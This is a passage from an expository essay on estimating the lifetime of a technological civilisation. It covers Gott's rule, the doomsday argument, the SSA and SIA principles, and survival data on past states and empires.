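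Gott had offered a different derivation. He began with the prior 1/T, which spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, and multiplied it by another 1/T because any given moment is a smaller share of a longer life. Caves replies that this omits a third factor, T, because long-lived things are more likely to be in progress when somebody looks. In the imaginary galaxy, for example, a quarter of the civilisations that begin are long-lived, but more than three-quarters of those in progress are. The factor of T cancels the second 1/T, leaving the original prior minus the lifetimes that the present age rules out.

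In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six older than ten, he offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance of reaching that age, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 in total. Gott declined, saying that he did not bet and that the rule applied to a dog drawn at random from the whole list. By June 2008 all six had died and Caves would have won every bet, which had a 1 in 64 chance under the rule.

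Gott's answer is reasonable for the dogs, since the oldest six on a list are special by definition. It is awkward for forecasting our own civilisation, because we know its age too. But Caves could bet safely because he knew how long dogs live. Nobody knows how long civilisations last, so we can't tell whether eighty years is young or old for one.

Caves accepts the rule in that situation, where we can identify no natural time scale, but he thinks such situations are rare. He argues that human institutions usually have time scales, such as the thirty years in which one generation takes over from another. The journal Nature was 123 years old in 1993, and the rule gave it an even chance of lasting another 123 years. If journals face a constant one-in-sixty risk of closing each year, that chance is 13 per cent. If the risk falls slowly with age, it is 30 per cent. Civilisations might also have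 time scales, perhaps the decades in which armies replace their weapons or the centuries in which people exhaust an oil field. We do not know which of these, if any, governs survival.

### Geysers, walls and weddings

Monton and Kierland think that Caves's argument goes too far. They imagine a visitor to a geyser park who knows nothing about how long geysers erupt. She reads on signs that one geyser has been erupting for ten minutes and its neighbour for ten years. She would not be surprised if the first stopped while she watched, but she would be astonished if the second did. She should therefore expect the second to keep erupting for longer. Monton and Kierland call this a Gott-like shift, and they defend it more firmly than they defend Gott's exact numbers.

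They reply to the objection about the missing factor of T that a prior can describe the geysers now erupting instead of all the geysers there will ever be, in which case it already includes the effect Caves wants to add. Either reading is allowed, and they think it reasonable for someone with no information to treat every time scale alike among the things she actually meets. They concede that people nearly always have some information. For example, a marriage will not last 500 years, and a person's expected remaining life shrinks with age after infancy. They and Caves agree that whether age lengthens or shortens the forecast depends on the prior.

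The factor of T applies to an observer who might have come too early or too late, as a tourist in Berlin might have done. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, argues that Gott's method works only if the observer could not have looked before the thing began or after it ended. Humans asking about their own species meet that condition, because no human could ask from outside it. Humans asking about industrial society do not, because people lived before industry and may live after it. The method therefore suits the species better than a technological civilisation, although Bostrom objects that even for the species it ignores everything else we know about the risks.

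Gott says that wedding guests should not use his rule to predict how long the marriage will last, because they came to see it begin. Radio astronomers began asking how long civilisations last partly because they were frightened of nuclear weapons, which were then about fifteen years old. If people tend to ask this question when their power to destroy themselves is new, then we are more like the wedding guests than like people who arrive at a random time.

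Sober goes further and argues that nobody can justify Gott's assumption without evidence. The assumption has consequences that we can check. Of the barriers that governments build to divide a people, one in forty that have stood for eight years should stand for more than another 312. One in forty repressive regimes that reach fifty years should last for more than another 1,950. Sober doubts both. A longer past also doesn't always go with a longer future. The biologist Leigh Van Valen found that the extinction risk of groups such as genera and families of species did not depend on their age. When there are no data, Gott would apply his rule, but Sober expects that most biologists would say to go and collect some.

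Monton and Kierland reply that this is little help when no data are available, and that Gott would defer to data anyway. They think Sober's refusal to make a forecast is rational but hard to live by, since he would have to find the end of a geyser millions of years old no more surprising than the end of one that began seconds ago. For civilisations, a position between Gott's and Sober's seems sensible. Age carries some information, but the exact formula 1/(1 + Y) depends on a prior that nobody has any evidence for.

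### Why older things might last longer

A book that has been in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. This is the Lindy effect. The essayist Nassim Taleb attributes it to some things growing stronger under stress. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that it can arise without anything growing stronger, as long as the hazard rate (the chance of ending in a given year) stays the same and we don't know what it is.

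Suppose a civilisation's yearly risk of ending is equally likely to be 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The average risk is then 2.55 per cent, and the chance of surviving a century is 46 per cent. If the civilisation survives eighty years, the higher risk becomes very unlikely, because a civilisation facing it would have less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. The average risk falls to about 0.2 per cent, and the chance of surviving another century rises to 89 per cent. The civilisation's actual risk has not changed, but we have learned that it was probably the lower one all along.

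Ord's general case spreads belief evenly over every constant hazard rate from zero to some maximum K. The chance of lasting beyond time t is then the average of all the exponential curves:

S(t) = (1 − exp(−Kt))/(Kt)

When Kt is large, the exponential term becomes negligible and S(t) falls as 1/t. Caves showed that Gott's rule requires this curve. Laplace's rule is also based on a uniform prior over constant hazard rates, so all three approaches give the same forecast.

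Other assumptions lead to different predictions. The table uses a civilisation eighty years old. Its second and third rows assume that all sizes of hazard, up to a high maximum, are equally likely. The fourth row follows a model of Taleb's, which Ord describes, where a thing's strength drifts up and down at random and the thing ends when its strength falls below some minimum.

| What governs the danger | Median time left | Chance of another century |
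|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, known to be 1% a year | 69 years, at any age | 37% |
| Constant hazard of unknown size | 80 years | 44% |
| Hazard of unknown size that grows in proportion to age | 33 years | 20% |
| Strength that drifts at random | 240 years | 67% |

In the third row, the danger grows every year, but the forecast still lengthens with age because each year survived is evidence that the danger started small. A civilisation 160 years old would have a median of 66 years left. The forecast does not lengthen with age if the danger grows exponentially, as the risk of death does for people in later life.

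This reasoning suits a young civilisation under three conditions. First, the danger must have been fairly steady, or have changed only slowly, over the whole period we count, so the years before 1945 are no evidence about nuclear weapons. Second, it must be possible that the hazard rate is very close to zero. Ord shows that if we are sure the rate exceeds some minimum, the forecast eventually stops lengthening. Asteroids and giant eruptions set such a minimum for human extinction, but it is low enough to make little difference after eighty years. Third, we must have no better information. An insurer that has seen millions of deaths hardly changes its estimate of human mortality when one more person survives, and a reliable theory of how civilisations fail would similarly outweigh our eighty years of survival.

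### Which clock?

Gott's rule gives a different forecast for each starting date.

| Clock | Age in 2026 | 95% range for the time left | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spaceflight | 65 years | 20 months to 2,535 years | 39% |
| Reaching space | 82 years | 2 years to 3,200 years | 45% |
| Industry | 265 years | 7 years to 10,300 years | 73% |
| Agriculture | 12,000 years | 300 years to 470,000 years | 99% |
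| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 7,700 years to 11.7 million years | 99.97% |

These rows do not contradict one another, because each refers to a different ending. Forecasts go wrong when they use the age of one thing to predict the end of another. In Scientific American's *How Much Time Does Humanity Have Left?*, the astronomer Avi Loeb takes the technological era to be about a century old and concludes that we are likely to survive "a few centuries but not much longer". But Gott's formula gives an era that old a one-in-four chance of lasting more than another three centuries, and a one-in-ten chance of lasting more than another nine. The technological era could also end without humanity ending.

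Timing whatever we expect to end does not give a technological civilisation a definite age, because people can define it as beginning with steam engines or with rockets and atomic bombs. The society that launched the V-2 in 1944 already existed in 1943, and Gott's principle does not determine whether the launch began a new civilisation or continued an existing one.

Ord's account suggests a better choice, which is to start the clock when the danger began. For nuclear war, that gives an age of 81 years. But the rule then gives absurd results for recent dangers. If a new threat appeared last year, the rule would give it one chance in 101 of lasting another century, without showing whether it was more likely to end by destroying us or by going away. The nuclear clock has the same problem, because it would stop whether countries disarmed or went to war. To judge which is more likely, we need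 to know about the weapons and the people who control them, as well as how long the danger has existed.

Even with the start settled, we can measure the past in different units. Sober recalls an objection from S. Goodman in Nature in 1994. Someone who knows nothing about how many years a thing will last also knows nothing about the square root of that number, but spreading belief evenly over one does not spread it evenly over the other. Bostrom applies Gott's rule to births instead of years, because most of the people who have lived so far were born late in human history. With about 60 billion births so far, the 95 per cent range is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion more. If the population settles at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 150 million births a year, and the range becomes roughly 10 to 15,000 years. Counted in years, with Gott's figure for the age of the species,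 it was 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Both ranges apply the same rule to human extinction, but they overlap only between 5,100 and about 15,000 years from now.

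## Does our place among all humans suggest an early end?

One argument is based on births instead of years and does not rely on Gott's rule. The physicist Brandon Carter thought of it first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie did so in 1989. It starts from a person's birth rank, her place in the order in which humans are born. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, puts the rank of people alive today at about 100 billion. Other writers use 50, 60 or 70 billion, partly because they disagree about which of our ancestors were human.

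If humanity lasts another million years or settles other planets, hundreds of trillions of people may eventually live, and everyone alive today will be among the earliest 0.1% of humans. If humanity dies out within a few centuries, our place is not unusual. From this, Carter and Leslie infer that an early end is more likely than we would otherwise think, an inference known as the doomsday argument.

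### A thousandfold shift

Suppose the total number of humans who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. With the smaller total, half of all humans have already been born, and at 150 million births a year the other half would be born in about 670 years. With the larger total, births would continue at that rate for 1.3 million years.

The argument treats you as equally likely to hold any of the N ranks. The likelihood of your rank r is therefore

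P(r | N) = 1/N if N is at least r, and 0 otherwise

Your birth rank is a thousand times as likely if 200 billion humans ever live as if 200 trillion do. The factor depends only on the two totals, so it would be the same if your rank were 60 billion. A Bayesian update therefore multiplies the odds of an early end by 1,000. For someone who gave it a 1 per cent chance, the odds rise from 1:99 to 1,000:99, a probability of about 91 per cent.

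| Chance of an early end before considering rank | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% |
| 5% | 98% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 50% |
| one in a million | 0.1% |

*The Doomsday Argument* applies the reasoning to urns, where it looks sound. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10, and another holds balls numbered 1 to a million. Somebody tosses a coin to choose an urn, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The probability that the ball came from the urn with ten balls is 99.999 per cent. Leslie thinks that learning your birth rank is like drawing the ball.

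He also stresses that the argument changes a probability but doesn't fix a date. Someone with very good reasons to expect a long future can still expect one, as the last row shows. He hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to reduce the dangers. He concedes in *Testing the Doomsday Argument* (1994) that the argument is weaker if the world is radically indeterministic, because there may not yet be a fixed total for anyone to have a place in. He thinks it might then show only that we should not be highly confident of a long future.

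Leslie describes the aim as finding a hypothesis that makes our position ordinary, but the formula doesn't quite do that. Because 1/N is largest when N is smallest, the total that best fits your rank is the rank itself, which would make you the last human ever born. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the Bayesian version therefore counts against large totals, regardless of whether the beginning, middle or end of history is special.

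A small total need not mean early extinction either, because the argument concerns how many humans are born, not how long the species lasts. If a collapse left ten million people, with perhaps 300,000 births a year, it would take them more than 300,000 years to add another 100 billion. So even with the smaller total, technological civilisation could end soon while the species lasts as long again as it already has. Bostrom also notes that our descendants might change so much that they no longer count as human. We cannot tell from the argument which of these outcomes to expect.

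### Are you a random human?

The likelihood 1/N comes from a principle that Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, or SSA. Under SSA, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class who actually exist. Here the reference class is every human who will ever live.

Under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption (SIA), you should treat your own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. If 200 trillion people will ever live, there are a thousand times as many chances for one of them to be you as there would be with 200 billion. Combined with SSA, SIA exactly cancels the doomsday shift. The philosopher Dennis Dieks raised this objection in 1992. Paul Bartha and Christopher Hitchcock developed a version in 1999, and the physicist Ken Olum developed another in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible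 observers* (2000).

The algebra takes two lines. Write P(N) for the probability of a total N before you consider your existence or your rank. SIA multiplies it by the number of people, and the rank then divides it by the same number:

P(N | you exist) ∝ N × P(N)

P(N | you exist with rank r) ∝ (1/N) × N × P(N) = P(N), for every N of at least r

With a 1 per cent prior on the early end, your existence lowers its odds from 1 : 99 to 1 : 99,000. Your birth rank then raises them by a factor of 1,000, back to 1 : 99.

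Olum uses a thought experiment to isolate the question that determines whether this is reasonable. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, knowing all this, and find that its number is 10 or lower. Under SSA alone, you start with a 50 per cent chance of heads. A low room number is certain after heads but has only a 1 per cent chance after tails, so you end up 99 per cent sure of heads. Under SIA, you start 99 per cent sure of tails, because tails creates far more people, and the low number brings you back to 50 per cent.

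Olum then replaces God with an experimenter who has a large pool of volunteers. In one version she fills the rooms with volunteers picked at random. Being picked at all is good evidence that she needed a thousand people, and everyone agrees that the final answer is 50 per cent. In the other version she has promised you a place whatever the coin does, so being picked is no evidence about the coin, and everyone agrees on 99 per cent. The dispute is over which version is more like being born. Olum chooses the first because everyone God creates can reason in the same way, and the experimenter could not have promised a place to all thousand volunteers if the coin might call for only ten.

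Leslie objected that nobody is waiting to be born, yet SIA seems to treat us as souls who had a better chance of getting a body when more bodies were available. Olum replied that SSA needs an equally strange assumption, that you were bound to exist however the coin fell, although most of the other people were not. Neither side has a neutral way to settle this, so philosophers have mostly tested SIA and SSA by what else they imply.

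### What each assumption costs

The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's story of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed cosmology down to two theories that the evidence supports equally, one of which predicts a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run an experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother. She says that her own existence makes the theory with more observers a trillion times as likely. Even a contrary result would hardly change her mind, because the chance of experimental error is far greater than one in a trillion.

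Olum accepts that the philosopher is right if the two theories were equally likely before anyone counted observers. But he suggests that a theory might deserve a lower starting probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes. Otherwise a crank could claim that every planet has unimaginably many copies on other planes, and SIA would make his theory nearly certain. This discount cancels SIA's preference for the larger universe, but Olum has to confine it to cosmology. If we also lowered the starting probability of human futures in proportion to the number of people in them, we would bring back the factor 1/N and with it the doomsday argument.

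Other critics think the case for SIA is weak even without the presumptuous philosopher objection. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković (2001) finds several of the arguments for SIA flawed or inconclusive, and says that anyone who rejects the doomsday argument needs a different reason for doing so.

SSA also faces a presumptuous philosopher problem. Joe Carlsmith defended the original philosopher in *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021), and in his doctoral thesis a year later he changed the story so that both cosmological theories put the Earth at the centre of the universe. SIA then favours neither theory, because both have the same number of people at the centre. SSA favours the smaller universe by a trillion to one, because a random observer in the larger one would almost certainly not be at the centre.

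A stranger example, which Olum takes from Bostrom, concerns a nearby star with a 90 per cent chance of exploding as a supernova, which would do great damage on Earth without killing everyone. Humanity firmly plans to colonise space if the star explodes and to stay at home otherwise. If colonisation would multiply the number of people who ever live by a thousand, SSA lowers the chance of the explosion from 90 per cent to 0.9 per cent, even if the star exploded years ago and the light has yet to arrive. In *The Doomsday argument, Adam & Eve, UN⁺⁺, and Quantum Joe* (2001), Bostrom wrote that such cases seem to imply backward causation and psychic powers. He has argued that the implications are less bad than they look. Olum thinks it simpler to conclude that the reasoning is wrong.

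These examples don't settle which side is right. But the supernova case is a more serious problem for the doomsday argument than the presumptuous cosmologist is for SIA. It has the same structure as the doomsday argument, and in it a choice that affects how many people will be born seems to change the odds of an unrelated event. The cosmologist's mistake, if it is one, concerns theories of the universe. Applied to human survival, SIA leaves us with whatever estimate we had from studying the dangers.

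### Whose ranks count?

Anyone who uses SSA must also say who belongs to the reference class. Leslie thought we could choose the class to suit the question, just as someone sampling coloured balls may count all the red ones or only the dark red ones. For example, a person with haemophilia could count earlier haemophiliacs and estimate how many there will ever be.

Bostrom shows that the freedom to choose a reference class leads to contradictions. If the class is everyone born on the day you were born or later, you are among its first members and should expect the world to end very soon. Leslie replied that a sensible prior would make such an early end so unlikely that it would remain unlikely after the update. But adjusting the prior cannot fix a second case, in which one class is all humans and the other is people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA.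 Assume that such people will exist for as long as humans do, and that your prior for humanity dying out before 2100 is 25 per cent. The two classes then give different answers, although the question and the prior are the same.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal (2006) rejects the doomsday argument mainly because its forecast depends on whom we include in the class of humans. If the class might include other great apes, then research into whether apes can learn language would affect our forecast of whether humans will colonise the galaxy. Neal thinks that deciding who counts as human is an ethical judgement, if it is anything, and should not influence our beliefs about facts. He also questions why we should count people rather than, for example, intellectual communities. There were many such communities in the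 past, and there is one now. A collapse would produce many again, while a civilisation that spread through the galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one. Because the doomsday argument favours futures that add fewer members to the class, it would then favour colonisation over collapse.

### Conditioning on every memory

Neal's alternative, which he calls full non-indexical conditioning, does without a reference class. You take into account everything you know, including all your memories, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher. But you treat this evidence only as the fact that somebody with exactly these memories exists, and ignore the further fact that this person is you. Philosophers call information of that last kind "indexical". Other examples are "I am here" and "it is now Tuesday".

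Your memories include roughly when you were born, so only someone with about your birth rank, r, could have them. The chance that the person at that rank has your memories is tiny, but it is the same whether 100 billion or 199.9 trillion people come later. The fact that someone has your memories therefore shows only that the total number of humans, N, is at least r, and the doomsday argument's shift toward a smaller N disappears.

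Neal also shows why SSA and SIA together give the same result. Let C be the number of people in the class and D the number who share all your evidence. SIA multiplies the probability of a hypothesis by C, and SSA multiplies it by D/C. The product is D, so the choice of class doesn't matter, provided that the class includes everyone who could have had your evidence. The method shares part of SIA's problem, since a universe with more observers is more likely to contain someone with your memories. Neal accepts this result when two theories differ in how densely observers are spread through space. When they differ in the size of the universe, he thinks no clear conclusion follows.

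Brewer, who earlier studied what life's early start on Earth can show, has since proposed a compromise with two colleagues. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, keep Neal's rule that you should use all your memories, but they add the step that he left out. Their reasoner is called Alice. Her evidence is that she exists, and also that she is the one selected from all the observers there are. For her birth rank k this gives

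P(Alice exists and Alice is selected) = ε × (1/N), for N of at least k

where ε is the tiny chance that the person at rank k has all of Alice's other characteristics. Neal's method stops at ε. The second factor is SSA's, and the doomsday argument returns with it.

No one has actually selected Alice, but Brewer and colleagues ask us to imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories. If the universe contains N observers, the professor cannot predict which one is using the program, so each has a probability of 1/N. They include this factor because they think Neal's method leads to overconfident conclusions about life elsewhere. In one example, Alice has spent her life in a cell and knows almost nothing about the world. With a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, Neal's method would make her 99.9 per cent sure that life begins on more than one suitable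 planet in a thousand. With the 1/N factor, she learns only that the universe was likely to produce at least one observer.

They call the effect of 1/N on humanity's prospects mild. That is hard to accept unless we already have strong evidence about the future population, or are comparing totals that differ by a factor of only two or three. If our prior spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, from our own birth rank up to a million times that number, the chance that the total will be less than ten times our rank is one in six before the update and nine in ten after it. Gott's rule also gives nine in ten when we apply it to births.

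Neal had tested the factor by applying the argument in reverse. In his example, an asteroid is about to kill everyone, and you are alone on South Georgia, on the far side of the planet from the impact, so you will be the last human to die and your rank from the end is 1. By the same formula, you should begin to suspect that historians have greatly exaggerated how many people lived in the past. Brewer and colleagues accept that the factor applies here, but reply that it would make little difference because we know so much about past populations. This is a good answer for the past, but we have no such knowledge of future populations, so it is much weaker as a reply to the doomsday argument itself.

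### Does the choice of class change the answer?

Brewer and colleagues also argue that the reference-class problem is only apparent, as long as the class is at least as large as the group we are asking about. Their main example is a woman who knows she was born in Wales but has no idea how many people live anywhere. The Welsh share of the world's population is the Welsh share of the United Kingdom's population multiplied by the United Kingdom's share of the world's. Her birth in Wales is evidence that each of these shares is large. It doesn't matter whether she thinks of herself as a random Briton or a random human, because she is estimating shares, and a larger class only adds another share to multiply by.

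They then apply this to the doomsday argument, with the genus *Homo* as the larger class. Let f be the share of all members of *Homo* who belong to *Homo sapiens*. Drawing Alice from the whole genus instead of our species multiplies the likelihood by f. Brewer and colleagues describe this as a constant factor, which would cancel, but it is constant only if f is the same under every hypothesis about our future. Neanderthals and the other species of *Homo* are extinct, so their total number is fixed, and f rises as more of us are born. If those species had 50 billion members in all, f would be 80 per cent if 200 billion *Homo sapiens* ever lived and 99.98 per cent if 200 trillion did.

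The error is small here because there are few extra members. The table shows the results for other classes. Throughout, we use our two totals, start from a 1 per cent chance of an early end, and assume that about ten billion people have been born since 1945.

| Who is in the class | Size if the end is early | Size if it is late | Factor in favour of an early end | Chance of an early end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
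| People born since 1945 | 110 billion | 199.9 trillion | 1,800 | 95% |
| All *Homo sapiens* | 200 billion | 200 trillion | 1,000 | 91% |
| All *Homo*, with 50 billion others | 250 billion | 200.05 trillion | 800 | 89% |
| Humans and one alien species of 200 trillion | 200.2 trillion | 400 trillion | 2 | 2% |
| Humans and a thousand such species | 200,000.2 trillion | 200,200 trillion | 1.001 | 1% |

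By Brewer and colleagues' own condition, the first row is too narrow for a question about all humans. It suits the question of how many people will ever live in a technological civilisation, if we assume that all future people will. Among the classes that meet the condition, the chance of an early end still ranges from 1 to 91 per cent. The choice of class makes no difference if the rest of the class grows in proportion to humanity, but we have no reason to think that the number of aliens depends on how long humans last. Brewer and colleagues' general claim is therefore too strong for the doomsday argument, although they do say that f must stay in the calculation when the question is the size of our own species, and they leave a formal theory of reference classes for later.

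Bostrom had reached the result in the last row with a different argument. In *Anthropic Bias* (2002), he imagines that we know of a million civilisations that will each contain 200 billion people and a million that will each contain 200 trillion. We belong to one of them but cannot tell which kind. Both kinds contain the same number of people who rank among the first 200 billion in their civilisation, so an early rank does not help us tell which kind ours is, and we are left with our ordinary estimate of the dangers. Olum finds it absurd that our prospects should depend on whether there are people in regions of the universe that can never affect us.

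Counting aliens as observers does not always remove the shift. If we don't know how common long-lived civilisations are, part of the shift remains, and it affects our estimate of how long technological civilisations typically last as well as how long ours will. Suppose that either nine civilisations in ten are small and one is large, or the other way round, and that we think both equally likely. People with early ranks make up about one observer in 100 if most civilisations are small and one in 900 if most are large. SSA then raises the chance that most are small from 50 per cent to 90, and the chance that ours is small from 50 per cent to 82. SIA cancels this shift too, by favouring the universe with nine times as many observers.

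### From people to species

The physicist Daniel Whitmire (2017), in *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, thinks the doomsday argument goes wrong by including people who do not yet exist. During the Second World War, the Allies estimated the number of German tanks from the serial numbers of captured tanks. The method worked because these came from the tanks already built, and it could not have predicted how many the Germans would build later. Whitmire says you could not have been Cleopatra or Buck Rogers, the spaceman of science fiction, so you are not a random draw from all humans.

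He therefore assumes that we are typical of the technological species that exist now, and that there are at least a hundred of them. He defines a technological species as a biological one that has electronic devices and can significantly affect its planet's environment. Humans have met this definition for about a century, so if we are typical, most of the others are also young. He counts us as typical if our age falls within the middle 95 per cent of ages. If ages were spread evenly from zero to some maximum, that maximum could be no more than 4,000 years. Assuming instead that ages cluster around our own, he concludes that the typical technological species lasts about 500 years or less.

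He adds that we are the first technological species on Earth. Land animals can probably survive here for another 1.3 billion years, which leaves time for others to evolve after us. He estimates that the whole period offers between 4.6 and 23 opportunities for a technological species to evolve. If such species usually died out and left the biosphere intact, our chance of being the first would be at most one in 4.6. If they usually destroyed it, every technological species would be the first on its planet. Starting from even odds, he calculates a probability of 82 to 96 per cent that technological species typically destroy their biospheres when they die out.

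This step has gaps. We may not be the first technological species because, as Wright and colleagues noted, an earlier one might have left no trace that we could recognise. And if technological species were very rare, nearly all of them would be first anyway. Whitmire replies that we would then expect to appear near the end of the habitable period, whereas we appeared in the first 4 to 22 per cent of it. But a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any time in the period, so it would fall in the first 22 per cent about one time in five. Because he has already concluded that technological species are short-lived, his estimate also leaves out the possibility that the first species usually survives and prevents others from evolving.

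The argument therefore rests on our being typical in age, which is its weakest premise. People could not ask how long technological species last until they belonged to one, and they asked almost at once. Whitmire acknowledges that other young species would reach the same conclusion whether or not it was true of them, and that the same method would allow a lifespan of up to 5,000 years if we asked in a thousand years' time, or up to five million if we asked in a million. He answers that these later dates matter only if the typical species survives that long, which his estimate makes very unlikely, but this answer relies on the very estimate in dispute.

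We can check the premise by imagining two universes. In one, every technological species lasts 300 years, and in the other, every one lasts a million. In both, each species reaches the age of 100 and calculates from its age that it probably has a few centuries left. In the second universe, every species is wrong by a factor of thousands, and the calculation can't show which universe we are in. A visitor who chose a species at random and found it to be a century old would have strong evidence for the first universe, but a species that finds itself a century old has none, because it was certain to pass through that age in either universe.

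Whitmire says the average lifetime could be long even if he is right about the typical species. If 99 per cent of technological species lasted a century and 1 per cent lasted a billion years, the average would be about ten million years, the figure Sagan proposed in 1963.

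## Can a rate be borrowed from past states or from other species?

Caves could safely bet against Gott because he knew how long dogs usually live. We have no such record for technological civilisations, but historians have dates for hundreds of past states, and palaeontologists have extinction rates for many groups of animals. If humanity belongs with either the states or the animal species, we can use their record instead of inventing a prior. The estimates would differ greatly, because past states lasted a few centuries on average, while mammal species typically last hundreds of thousands of years or more.

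### How long states have lasted

Around 2000, astronomers' guesses at L ranged from ten years to ten million, with a mean of about 50,000. In *Why ET Hasn't Called*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2002) found this perplexing, because he thought history offered plenty of data. He added up the durations of 60 civilisations, from Sumeria and eight dynasties of Egypt to six modern states of Europe and America. The total was 25,234 years, an average of 420.6 years each. The 28 civilisations since the fall of Rome averaged 304.5 years. With the conservative values he chose for the other terms of the Drake equation, the number of civilisations in the galaxy is 0.008 × L, which gives 400 if L is 50,000 years and 3.4 if L is his overall average.

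His average is probably too low, because he counted states that still existed as though they had ended in 2002. If the hazard rate is constant, the best estimate of the mean is the total number of years lived divided by the number of ends, since a surviving state adds years but no end. If eight of the 60 still existed, for example, the estimate would rise from 421 years to 485. The error is largest for recent states. One founded in 1776 could add at most 226 years to a list drawn up in 2002, however long it goes on to last. Shermer took the lower figure for recent states as a sign that L shrinks as societies become more modern and technological, but some of the drop comes from treating surviving states as ended.

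Samuel Arbesman avoided this problem in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) by using only ancient cases, 41 empires from a data set by Rein Taagepera covering 3000 BCE to 600 CE. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, their mean duration was 220 years, and an exponential curve fitted the spread of durations well. That curve implies a constant hazard rate of 1 in 220 a year, or about 0.45 per cent, regardless of an empire's age.

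Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years and found a mean lifespan of 298 years and a median of 210. The exponential curve again fitted, and the data did not depart significantly from it in a standard statistical test. That test is lenient because Ciliberti set the curve's mean from the same data, and he notes that passing it does not prove the curve right. *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience* also puts the median for premodern societies at about 200 years.

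Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies societal collapse, expanded Arbesman's list for a BBC article in 2019. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, Kemp (2024) calls his 2019 list incomplete and replaces it with one of more than 440 states, from the first Egyptian dynasties to 2021.

### Do states grow frailer with age?

After seeing Kemp's 2019 graphic of states rising and falling, the ecologist Marten Scheffer thought of applying survival analysis, the method actuaries use for human deaths, to states, and Kemp joined the project, according to the University of Exeter. The method measures, for each age, what share of the states that reached it ended soon afterwards. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after a state was founded and then stayed roughly level.

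Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* describes a sample of 324 premodern states and contrasts their ageing with that of humans. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, so hardly anyone lives past a hundred. The risk for states levels off, so a few lasted far longer than the rest. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) adds that a separate database of 291 societies gave similar results. Scheffer and colleagues list several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing inequality, increasing complexity and institutions that extract wealth from the population.

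This contradicts Arbesman and Ciliberti, and the way each list was made may explain part of the disagreement. Arbesman measures an empire's lifespan from its "adulthood" instead of its founding, which removes the early years in which Scheffer and colleagues found the lowest risk. Ciliberti's list includes regimes that lasted only a few years, such as the kingdom Queen Zenobia ruled from Palmyra. Kemp includes a state only if its institutions could work without a charismatic ruler, which probably leaves out many states that ended early.

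States may also be ageing even if the curve is flat. If some states are more fragile than others, the fragile ones fall first, so the average risk among the survivors drops even though no state has changed. Ord explains the Lindy effect by the same sorting. Ageing could cancel the drop in average risk and leave the curve flat. Sorting cannot make the curve rise, so if Kemp's dates are sound, some states did become more fragile.

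For a civilisation eighty years old, however, the dispute changes little. Suppose the yearly risk rises evenly from zero at the founding to 0.8 per cent at the age of 200 and then stays there. These invented numbers match the shape that Scheffer and colleagues describe and give a mean lifetime of about 214 years. The table compares this with a constant risk that gives the same mean lifetime.

| Age now | Chance of another century if risk is constant | Chance if risk rises for 200 years |
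|---|---|---|
| Just founded | 63% | 82% |
| 80 years | 63% | 59% |
| 200 years | 63% | 45% |

If our civilisation is eighty years old, the two forecasts happen to be close. Ageing would matter more if we dated our civilisation from British industrialisation in 1760, because it would already be past the dangerous two centuries and on the plateau.

Some researchers have looked for warning signs of collapse in the size of empires. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (2026) fits a single curve of growth, peak and decline to the territory of maritime, land-based and wartime empires. Ciliberti measured size by counting the modern countries each empire covered, and found that empires lasting under three centuries usually ended without shrinking first. Longer-lasting ones shrank over roughly the last fifth of their existence but were still large when they fell. Nobody has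 proposed a comparable measure for a civilisation that already covers the whole planet.

### What historians count as an end

The figure of two or three centuries is of limited use here because the end of a state was often a much smaller event than the end of a technological civilisation would be. Kemp writes that the dates in his list mark changes as different as the breakdown of a whole society, Rome's passage from republic to empire, and the replacement of one Chinese ruling family by another after a coup. One study he cites counts 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BCE and 1912, or about one a century. If imperial China is counted as a single state instead, it lasted more than 2,100 years.

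The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which hosts the data set, warns users not to confuse the entries with civilisations. It also offers a stricter version in which a state ends only when it loses its independence for more than 25 years. That version would still count a conquest as an end even if farmers kept paying the same taxes to a new ruler.

Where states usually ended by conquest, their people and technology passed to their neighbours. In *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a computer simulation of Old World history, only 30 per cent of states broke down from within, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Humanity has no neighbour to annex it. If we leave out the annexations, Arbesman's rate of 1 in 220 falls to about 1 in 730. But the largest empires in the simulation had few rivals able to invade them, and they all broke down from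 within. They did not last longer than smaller states, so having no neighbours may change how a society ends without making it last longer.

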